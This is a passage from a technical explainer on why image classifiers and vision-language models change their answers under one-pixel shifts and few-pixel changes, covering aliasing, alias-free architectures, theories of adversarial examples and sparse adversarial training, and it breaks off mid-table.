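Two of Azulay and Weiss's tests support this explanation. In the first, they varied the size of the photograph on its black background. At about 220 pixels, close to the size used in training, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the label changed about 30% of the time for the newer networks. In the second test, they used only ordinary crops and ranked the images by their similarity to the ten closest training images. The label almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time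 for the least typical. Unusual images are probably also harder to classify, so some of the difference may reflect small margins. Azulay and Weiss found that a network's confidence on an image also predicted how stable other networks were on it, but less well than similarity did.

Additional data augmentation made networks more tolerant of shifts only on images like those added in training. On CIFAR-10, training with small pictures on black backgrounds made a network steadier when such pictures were shifted, and training with enlarged crops did the same for enlarged crops.

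### Vision transformers and larger training sets

Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that when a vision transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it performs the same operation as a convolution with a stride of 16. If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, the grid of patches stays where it was, and a column of pixels from each patch moves into the next. This matters because the shift can change which details a patch boundary splits. In tests on pictures of coloured grids, *Grid2Matrix* (2026) found that simple classifiers could read a grid cell from the network's internal features more accurately when the cell lay inside one patch than when a boundary split it.

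Some researchers hoped that enormous training sets would solve the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, resized to 256 by 256 pixels, whose main object stays in view in every 224 by 224 crop. They shifted the crop by one pixel, so that one column or row left the picture and a new one entered. One test used a random shift. The other, a worst-case test, counted an image as changed if any allowed shift changed the result. There are only eight one-pixel shifts, including diagonals, so the worst case can be found by trying them all.

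They also defined the result in two ways, as the predicted label and as the nearest neighbour. To find the nearest neighbour, they took the network's internal description of the image, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and looked for the most similar description among those of 1,300 other images of the same class. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are large vision transformers, and OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet.

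| Network | Label changed, random shift | Label changed, worst case | Neighbour changed, random shift | Neighbour changed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour for almost 38% of images but the label for less than 7%. The label changes less often because it covers a large region of the space of descriptions, so most small movements stay inside it. The nearest neighbour is chosen from 1,300 images of the same kind, many of them about equally similar, so a slight movement can change which one is nearest. Shifman and Weiss call the change in the description "significant", but a new neighbour doesn't show that the description moved far. The label figure is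 the relevant one for someone who needs a label, while the neighbour figure matters for image search and other uses that depend on the description itself.

The results do not support the idea that more training data is enough to prevent these errors. ConvNeXt-L was slightly steadier than DINOv2 on all four measures, and OpenCLIP's labels changed about as often as those of the much older ResNet50. OpenCLIP was also the least accurate of the four models in this test, which may partly explain its instability. Larger shifts changed more labels. When the image could be shifted by up to nine pixels, the worst shift changed DINOv2's label for 16% of images.

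### Models that answer questions about images

The study behind the butterfly example, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, used a different, cyclic kind of shift, in which the columns pushed out on one side of the picture reappear on the other. In their main test, they moved each picture horizontally by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction and asked the same question each time. The two-pixel shift of the butterflies was an illustration separate from this test.

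On 560 images from NaturalBench, a set of questions about photographs, GPT-4o changed its answer after 8% of single shifts, and 19% of the images had at least one changed answer across eight shifts. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. If GPT-4o's changes had been spread randomly, about 49% of the images would have had at least one, so the changes must have clustered on certain images, which tended to be the hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, answered 79% of all NaturalBench questions correctly, but 88% of those on which no visual change altered its answer. On another set of questions, shifts affected 31% of its counting questions and 14% of those about the scene as a whole.

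Some of the changes in the two commercial models may not be due to the shifts. Models that run on a company's servers can answer the same request differently each time, even with random sampling switched off. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave inconsistent labels to 16% of 43 video clips over three identical runs. GPT-4o's rate of changed answers was 8% whether the images were shifted, padded and cropped, rescaled, or rotated by 30 degrees, so some of those changes may be background variation unrelated to the images.

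Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, avoided much of this uncertainty by running open models and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer after 6.2% of cyclic shifts, and 16.8% of images had at least one change, close to the figures for the older models. In a sample of about 28,000 shifted images, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong ones became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Larger models were no more stable. Across all the study's visual changes, including rotations and misleading text, the answer changed at least once for 38% of images with the 2-billion-parameter model, 48% with the 4-billion one and 40% with the 8-billion one.

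GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are long out of date, and the closest evidence on leading models from 2026 concerns other mild changes. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), Jung, Jeong and colleagues altered the exposure of pictures in a set of science questions by about half a stop. GPT-5.5 changed 9.6% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 changed 21.7%, although both were over 90% accurate on the original pictures. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 diagrams perfectly, both before and after a 6% perspective distortion. It got all 170 right when it transcribed the undistorted diagrams a second time, so the distortion had no more effect than repeating the request. Neither result shows how often these models' answers change after a shift of one or two pixels.

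### Remedies inside the network

The most direct remedy is to remove subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without it on CIFAR-10 and found that the network was perfectly insensitive to shifts and about as accurate as a version with stride (roughly 80%). This approach would require too much computation for large photographs.

In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed keeping the stride but blurring each map first, as in the worked example. This requires retraining the network. When Azulay and Weiss tested these networks on small pictures against a black background, one-pixel shifts still changed about 15% of the labels, and the rate reached 20% for the least typical crops. They attribute these changes to the non-linear steps that follow the blur.

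With a stride of 2, polyphase sampling splits a row into even and odd positions and keeps whichever set has the larger values, instead of always keeping the even ones. In the example, it keeps the even positions when the pattern is at 4 and the odd ones when it is at 5, so the sum is 1 both times. The result is exactly the same for cyclic shifts by whole pixels. But a shift by half a pixel blends neighbouring values into new ones, so neither set matches the original.

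Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free vision transformer also covers shifts by fractions of a pixel. They started from XCiT, a transformer that includes convolutional layers, and changed three main things:

1. The layers that turn the picture into patches no longer use stride directly. They compute every position, remove the ripples that are too fast for the coarser grid, and only then discard positions.
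2. Each non-linear step works on a temporarily enlarged map. The network then filters out the fast ripples that the step has created and shrinks the map again.
3. They removed the labels that tell the network where each patch is, since these change the result when the content moves.

XCiT's form of attention, the step that combines information from different patches, could stay the same. Ordinary attention compares patches with one another, while XCiT compares features. For each pair of features, it multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products. A shift moves both features together, so the total stays the same, much as it does in global pooling.

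The table shows results on ImageNet for the smallest version of the network. Shift consistency is the share of images whose label stayed the same after a random cyclic shift.

| XCiT-Nano | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| Polyphase sampling | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |

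The gain is even larger in the worst case. When an adversary could choose any shift of up to six pixels in each direction, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped from 70.4% to 50.9%, while the alias-free network's accuracy dropped from 70.5% to 69.9%.

The main drawback of the alias-free network is computing time. A larger version took 487 hours to train on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the ordinary network and 98 for polyphase sampling. It was also less accurate than the ordinary network when trained only on a small dataset. Without prior training on ImageNet, it scored 83.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, while the ordinary network scored 85.3%. Replacing the non-linear steps with polynomials would make the invariance mathematically exact, but it lowered the small network's ImageNet accuracy to 65.8%.

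*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) suggests running an already trained transformer four times, with the patch grid in a different place each time, and averaging the results. When the network had to label every pixel in street scenes, this raised the standard quality score only from 52.9 to 53.5 and took 4.2 times as long.

### Cyclic shifts and real camera movement

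The guarantees for polyphase sampling and alias-free networks apply to cyclic shifts, which no camera produces. A cyclic shift only rearranges the pixels, so every total can stay the same. When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and something new enters on the other. If a 224 by 224 image moves sideways by one pixel, the result differs from a cyclic shift in one column of 224 pixels. That is only 0.4% of the picture, but the proofs don't cover those pixels, and attacks that change even fewer pixels can do great harm.

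Shifman and Weiss tested realistic shifts on AFC, an alias-free convolutional network that is fully consistent under cyclic shifts. The worst one-pixel shift changed its label for 2.7% of images and its nearest neighbour for 10.2%. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures rose to 12.3% and 45.0%. AFC was still much steadier than the ordinary networks at one pixel, so its protection against cyclic shifts partly carries over to realistic ones. Michaeli and Soudry found that the alias-free transformer also kept higher worst-case accuracy under realistic shifts than the five other transformers they tested.

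Cyclic shifts may also be harsher than real ones in one respect, because they create a seam where the left edge of the picture meets the right edge. This seam could have inflated the results for question-answering models. It probably wasn't the main cause, because padding or cropping the pictures, which creates no seam, affected about as many images in Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests.

### Choosing the same crop every time

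Shifman and Weiss's remedy works on realistic shifts and leaves the network unchanged. A program scores every possible smaller crop of an image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, nearly all the same crops are still available. If the highest-scoring crop is among them, the network receives the same input as before, so it gives the same answer.

Any score works if it depends only on the pixels inside the crop, because the same crop then always gets the same score. The score doesn't have to identify the object. One of the two scoring rules multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers. The other uses a simple filter that responds to blob-like regions.

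Suppose the image is n pixels wide, the crop k pixels wide, and the largest allowed shift Δ pixels. There are n − k + 1 possible crop positions in each direction. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that no allowed shift changes the choice is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

For 140-pixel crops from a 224-pixel image and a one-pixel shift, this is (83/87)², or 91%. The numerator counts the crop positions available in every shifted version, and the denominator counts those available in at least one. Actual results can be better, because the network may give the same answer for a different crop.

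With DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift then changed the neighbour for about 5% of images, down from 38%, and the label for at most 1.3%, down from 6.6%. But the network receives only 39% of the picture's area, and DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%, depending on the scoring rule. Other networks lost more accuracy. ConvNeXt-L, for example, fell from 83.5% to about 78 or 79%. A smaller crop would strengthen the guarantee but reduce accuracy further.

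The method handles only shifts by whole pixels, but a real camera can shift the image by a fraction of a pixel. The guarantee also weakens quickly as shifts grow, falling to 42% at nine pixels. At that distance, the worst-case shift still changed DINOv2's label for about 10% of images, compared with 16% without crop selection.

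## Why so small a change can cross the decision boundary

A classifier can label nearly every test image correctly and still misclassify a very slightly changed version of each one. Researchers have proposed many reasons since 2013, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that they have not reached a consensus. One difficulty is that "small" covers very different changes, so an explanation that works for a faint change to the whole image may fail for one recoloured pixel. Small shifts of the image fool networks mostly because of aliasing, which the other explanations leave out.

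### Many tiny changes that add up

The oldest of the explanations still in use needs only a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. Suppose an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

ε × m × n,

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this total grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

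A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by 8/255 (about 0.031) in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 = 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, a typical random change moves the score by only 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.017, 55 times less. This explains why changes found by search do so much more harm than random ones of the same size.

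Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier that chooses between two labels, no change of up to ε per value raises the loss more. The method increased such a classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also made non-linear networks misclassify 89.4% of digits and, in another test, 87% of CIFAR-10 images. The ε for the digits was 0.25, about eight times the usual limit of 8/255, but people could still read the altered digits.

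A deep network that replaces negative numbers with zero is only piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial copy lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more borders than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation, which goes too far because crossing a border matters little if the slopes on its two sides are similar. Salvatore and colleagues raise a better objection, which is that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one large step. If the scores were exactly linear, the extra steps would gain nothing. Linearity is therefore only an approximation, though a useful one for faint changes to the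 whole image.

### Why a single pixel is different

By the same arithmetic, changing one pixel's red, green and blue values by the full range from 0 to 1 moves the linear score by only 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, compared with 0.96 for the faint change. The pixel's weights would have to be 32 times the average to match the faint change. When one pixel does flip an answer, the image must already have been very close to the boundary, the pixel must be unusually influential, or the network must respond to it non-linearly.

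The gradient is a poor guide to the effect of recolouring a pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the correlation between the change in the margin predicted by the gradient and the true change. It was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist faint changes, −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. Even at a correlation of 0.28, the predictions account for only 8% of the variation in the true change.

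The gradient's largest predictions could be the most misleading. On a robust ImageNet ResNet-18, the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted drops in the margin should have lowered it by an average of 0.074, but they raised it by 0.020. The gradient was more useful for choosing a colour than a pixel. Among the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1, the one it ranked first was the best 26 to 36% of the time on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 12.5% by chance.

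A bound in the paper explains why the predictions can be so poor:

|true change − predicted change| ≤ λC/2.

C = 3 is the number of colour values per pixel, and λ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. The gradient gives the slope only at the starting colour. Let v be the change in colour and |v| its length. After a fraction t of the change, the slope may be off by up to λt|v|. Adding up these errors over the whole change gives at most λ|v|²/2, and |v|² can't exceed C because none of the three values can move by more than 1.

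The faint change to the whole image has an L2 length of 1.74, almost the same as the 1.73 for changing one pixel from black to white. If λ were 0.1 for both, the linear prediction could be off by up to 0.15 in either case. That is about a sixth of the 0.96 predicted for the faint change, but five times the 0.03 predicted for the pixel. The linear part therefore dominates when many values change together, but curvature can outweigh it when only three do. This comparison is rough, since λ may be larger for a change that involves all the values. The paper doesn't estimate λ, and the gradient of a piecewise linear network jumps at the borders between regions, so the bound explains the pattern but doesn't predict the numbers.

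The measurements come from images that had withstood up to 1,000 steps of a search and already had other pixels changed. The search may have already changed the pixels whose effects the gradient predicted well, so the correlations are weaker evidence about the first pixel changed in a clean image.

These attacks are partly linear. When the search swapped one changed pixel for another, the true effect was almost exactly the sum of the effects of dropping the old pixel and adding the new one, with a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00. So small contributions seem to add up across pixels, even though the gradient can't be used to predict how much each pixel will contribute.

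Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, offer an argument made for changes to a few values. It runs as follows for a network that recognises ten digits:

1. Take a picture of a 7 and a picture of a 3. Blending the first gradually into the second moves the network's ten scores along a path.
2. Return to the 7 and freeze all but ten of its pixels. Inside one linear region, ten adjustable values are usually enough to control ten scores, just as ten equations in ten unknowns usually have a solution.
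3. Adjust the ten pixels so that the scores follow the same path. At the border of a region the equations change, so solve the new ones and carry on.
4. At the end of the path, the altered 7 has exactly the scores of the 3. However often the ten pixels have changed, the L0 distance is still ten.

In an experiment on a small network, Shamir and colleagues turned a 7 into each of the other digits by changing eleven of its 784 pixels, but failed with ten. Their method can get stuck at a border, and an eleventh pixel lets it get past.

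The argument assumes that a pixel can take any value, even one far beyond black or white. Without limits, changing a single value would be enough to flip a linear classifier's answer, as long as its weight differed between two labels. The number of pixels an attacker needs in practice therefore depends heavily on how far each one can move, which this theory leaves out. The theory also covers control of every score, which is more than an attacker needs. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this takes about 1,000 values, or 330 pixels, whereas 50 pixels are enough to cause some error on nearly every image. Shamir and colleagues also cite a theorem by Shafahi and others that keeps pixel values within their limits. It guarantees that a number of changes proportional to √n can cause an error, which is also far more than one.

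### High-dimensional geometry

Another family of explanations starts from the size of the space. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered one correctly classified image and the cloud of noisy copies around it, where the noise on each value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the network mislabels a share μ of the copies and that the boundary is flat. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

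d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1%, d is 2.33σ.

The number of dimensions, n, doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects how far the noisy copies are from the original. The typical distance is σ√n, or about 55σ for 3,072 values. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away and the nearest error is 0.23 away, about 24 times closer. In three dimensions, a typical copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off even 1% of the cloud has to pass very near its centre.

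Ford and colleagues then measured real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used an attack to look for the nearest error. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. In one ImageNet example, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. That prediction covers only the "miniature poodle" label, and another attack, which accepted any wrong label, found an error at 0.024.

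A flat boundary at a distance of 0.23 would also make few-pixel errors less surprising. If the direction towards the boundary involves all 3,072 values equally, changing one pixel's three values by their full range in the right direction moves the image 3/√3,072 = 0.054 closer to the boundary. Five such pixels would cross it, or about nine if each value has only half its range left to move. That is the right order of magnitude for CIFAR-10, where changing ten pixels can make a network misclassify nearly every image, but a single pixel would still fall well short of the boundary.

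The formula for d assumes a flat boundary, but a related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for error regions of any shape. Among regions containing the same share of noisy copies, one with a flat boundary keeps the copies as far from errors as possible. So if 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies must lie within 2.33σ of an error. The theorem gives no such bound for the clean image at their centre.

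Mathematicians call the general effect concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) defines it through a function α(ε), the largest share of points that can lie more than ε away from a set containing at least half of all points. On high-dimensional spheres, α falls exponentially as ε grows, so almost all points are close to any such set. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound of this type for artificial data on spheres. It links a classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error, and the networks they trained came close to it.

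Natural images are neither Gaussian nor spread evenly over a sphere, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice. The objection about the distribution of images has less force against Ford and colleagues, because the noise they add to an image is Gaussian. But they can't prove that errors in noise must exist. Their argument takes the error rate as given and assumes that a noisy copy keeps the label of the original.

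Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start from the structure of the data. If natural images lie on a surface with few dimensions, nearly every direction in the space of all possible images leads off that surface. The network trains only on points on the surface, so its decision boundary can separate those points well and still run close to them. But Salvatore and colleagues note that other researchers have found adversarial examples on the surface too, so this explanation is incomplete.

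Salvatore and colleagues' own explanation concerns the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen label with over 90% confidence. After collecting many such images, they estimated the number of dimensions in which the images varied:

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …),

where each v is the variance along one principal direction. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in the rest, the result is 10. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class gave about 10. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class gave about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. If a region extends in almost every direction, any image is likely to be near it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250.

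The link between dimension and robustness may partly come from the method. Random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions, so if a network becomes confident after a slight adjustment to the noise, the final images are still mostly noise and keep its high dimension. In that case, the measurement shows again that noise lies close to every class but doesn't explain why. Meaning seems to matter little, since for the multimodal model CLIP, a string of random letters gave about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom". The simple model behind the theory also predicts distances too large to explain such small changes. It treats each region as an ellipsoid, and the distance from a random point to the region falls from about 22 to 7 as the dimension rises, while a change of 8/255 to every value covers only 1.74.

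### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn faint patterns that predict the label, and that attackers alter those patterns. In geometric explanations, by contrast, the errors are accidents of where the boundary falls.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the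 label, so it does not favor "has ears" over an equally predictive faint texture that no one would notice.

Their best-known experiment tests whether such patterns are enough for learning:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a different label, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly, so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it is still plainly a dog.
3. Store it with the label "cat", and do the same with the rest of the training set.
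4. Train a new network on these images, which all look mislabelled, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new network did well on the ordinary test images. Since nothing visible in the training set connected cats with "cat", it must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned also held for real cats. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features, the trained network had almost no robustness.

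Two replies from August 2019 limit the conclusion. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the faint changes also contained traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's outline, and showed that these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. This concern applies when the new labels are random. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which every class has a fixed substitute, such as "cat" for all dogs. A network that relied on visible features in that version would label real dogs as cats in the final test, so success there is better evidence for invisible patterns.

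In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about real images. These examples exploit faults in one classifier, not patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes examples that exploit these features from those that don't, and describes the latter as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

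*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the invisible patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn a good general description of images from them alone, not just the labels of one task.

A non-robust feature can be defined for any set of allowed changes, including changes to a few pixels. But the relabelling experiment used faint changes to whole images, so it doesn't show that a few recoloured pixels carry patterns that predict real labels. A single bright dot in an odd place seems unlikely to carry such a pattern, because it resembles nothing in the training images.

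### Features that share directions

Another explanation, which Elhage and others tested on small artificial networks in 2022, is based on how networks store information. A layer's output is a list of numbers, and networks often seem to represent a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of such lists. If each list has d numbers, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than d features must let some of their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

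If a_j is the true strength of feature j and v_j its direction, the network reads the strength as

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small because few features are active in an image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the target. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

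Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control how much the features overlapped. With 30 classes represented in 10 dimensions, the changes found by an attack pointed almost exactly in the direction the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The results also help explain why an image that fools one network often fools another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, different training runs arranged the features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement each time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

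The results for image classifiers are more modest. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer before the final scores of a vision transformer and measured the correlation between the overlap of classes and an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but this network was only 59% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without the added layer, strong weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, had a similar effect to narrowing the layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they do not claim that it is necessary.

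Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that superposition may be the main cause. Their small networks stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, and generally became more vulnerable as they stored more. Training the same networks on adversarial examples reduced the overlap, so superposition and vulnerability each affected the other. Nobody can measure or adjust superposition directly in a full-size ResNet18, so the evidence there is indirect. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to split a layer's output into separate features, they found an average of 126 active features in the last layer for ordinary images and 351 for adversarial ones. An attack through interference should activate many features at once, but other causes could have the same effect. Neither study tested few-pixel attacks.

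### What human vision shows

People recognise the altered images without trouble, which shows that a system can read images well without making these particular mistakes. The number of pixels alone therefore doesn't explain the mistakes.

This comparison is unfair, however, because the attacker searched for changes that fool a network, using its gradients or thousands of its answers about one picture, and then showed the result to a person. Nobody can search a person's visual system in the same way, so people could have adversarial examples that no one has found. Salvatore and colleagues first describe networks as far less robust than human vision, then narrow this to the safer claim that the changes that fool networks do not fool people.

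This possibility is worth taking seriously because the isoperimetric inequality applies to any classifier, including a person. Suppose someone mislabelled only one in a billion noisy copies of an image, with σ = 0.1. Half of the copies would still lie within 0.60 of an error, while a typical copy is 5.54 from the original. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises this distance limit only from 0.23 to 0.60. The limit doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors in noise. People may come close to that at moderate noise levels, but we can't tell from the theorem whether they do.

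This doubt doesn't apply to shifts. There are only eight ways to shift an image by one pixel, so a person can look at all of them and an attacker gains little from searching. The alias-free networks described earlier keep the same label after about 99% of cyclic shifts, so the argument doesn't depend on human vision either. Most errors from tiny shifts therefore result from design choices.

### Which explanations compete

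Many of these explanations are compatible. Ford and colleagues' distances match those a linear classifier would produce, so their geometric explanation is nearly the same as the linear one. Superposition adds an account of which directions are sensitive. The explanations differ more clearly in what they imply an engineer should change.

| Explanation | What should reduce the errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
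| Local linearity | Units that respond less linearly | Goodfellow and colleagues report less vulnerability in one strongly non-linear type of network |
| Errors in noise | Fewer mistakes on noisy images | Training with noise also moved the boundary further away, in Ford and colleagues' tests |
| Non-robust features | Training data without the faint patterns | Rebuilt training images gave a fairly robust network |
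| Superposition | More dimensions for each feature | No errors found in small networks without overlap; indirect evidence in ResNet18 |
| Aliasing | Filtering out fast ripples before subsampling | Alias-free networks are much steadier under shifts |

The sharpest disagreement is between non-robust features and superposition. If non-robust features in the data are the cause, a larger network trained on the same images should learn the same fragile patterns. If the cause is superposition, which comes from a shortage of dimensions, a larger network could be more robust without any change to the data. Stevinson and colleagues' experiments on small networks don't settle the question, because their artificial data contained no misleading patterns to learn. The relabelling experiment doesn't settle it either, because Gorton and Lewis interpret its faint changes as overlapping combinations of useful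 features, which would also teach a new network something about real images.

None of the explanations predicts which single pixel will flip an answer. The most plausible account, which combines several of them, is that the image is already close to the boundary and the network responds non-linearly to an extreme colour that was rare in that position in its training images. This is inferred from how weakly gradients predict these flips, and no experiment has yet isolated the effect.

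Retraining a network on the same data should remove blind spots specific to the old weights, though the new weights will probably have others in different places. The retrained network should still pick up most of the same faint patterns in the data, so changes that exploit those patterns should continue to work.

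## Training networks to withstand few-pixel changes

Engineers can make a network more robust through adversarial training. Throughout training, a program alters images to fool the network, and the network is trained on these images with their correct labels.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss over N training images. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that an allowed change can cause:

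min_θ (1/N) Σ_i max_{δ_i} L(θ, x_i + δ_i).

Here δ_i is the change to image x_i, and L is the loss for that image's correct label. For few-pixel attacks, δ_i may alter at most k pixels. The attacker chooses δ_i to maximize the loss, and the trainer adjusts the network to minimize that maximum. Nobody knows a fast way to find the maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice trainers approximate it with an imperfect attack.

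Zhong and Liu used their own attack, Sparse-PGD, for this purpose. One step of their simpler method, sparse adversarial training (sAT), goes as follows:

1. Draw a small random batch of training images. For each image, choose k random pixels and random new colours.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run the attack for up to 20 rounds, adjusting the colours and the choice of pixels.
3. Stop working on an image once the network misclassifies it.
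4. Calculate the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

Each training update changes the weights slightly, so the next batch needs a new attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack can change up to 120 pixels (12% of the image) during training, but only 20 during testing. The higher training limit makes the network more robust.

Zhong and Liu's second method, sTRADES, uses a loss with two parts. The first is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and the second is a penalty that grows as the network's output on the altered image moves away from its output on the unaltered one. The first part keeps the network learning from unaltered images, which helps its accuracy on them.

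### Why resistance to faint changes carries over poorly

Most adversarial training uses faint changes to the whole image, usually up to 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. Changing 20 pixels by their full range in all three color channels gives an L2 distance of √60 = 7.7, about 15 times that L2 limit. Such training therefore never includes anything like a few-pixel attack.

Training against faint changes can leave a few pixels with as much influence as before. In the linear classifier described earlier, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the worst faint change moves the score by 0.96. Suppose that training sets nine-tenths of the weights to zero and keeps the rest. The worst faint change now moves the score by only 0.096. But about 100 pixels still have their old weights, three per pixel. Changing 20 of those pixels by the full range affects 60 weights and moves the score by 60 × 0.01 = 0.6,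 the same as before training.

The table shows results for real networks when an attacker may change 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Zhong and Liu tested one set of networks with sparse-AutoAttack, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a partly different set with its gradient-guided random search.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, sparse-AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, gradient-guided random search |
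|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | – |
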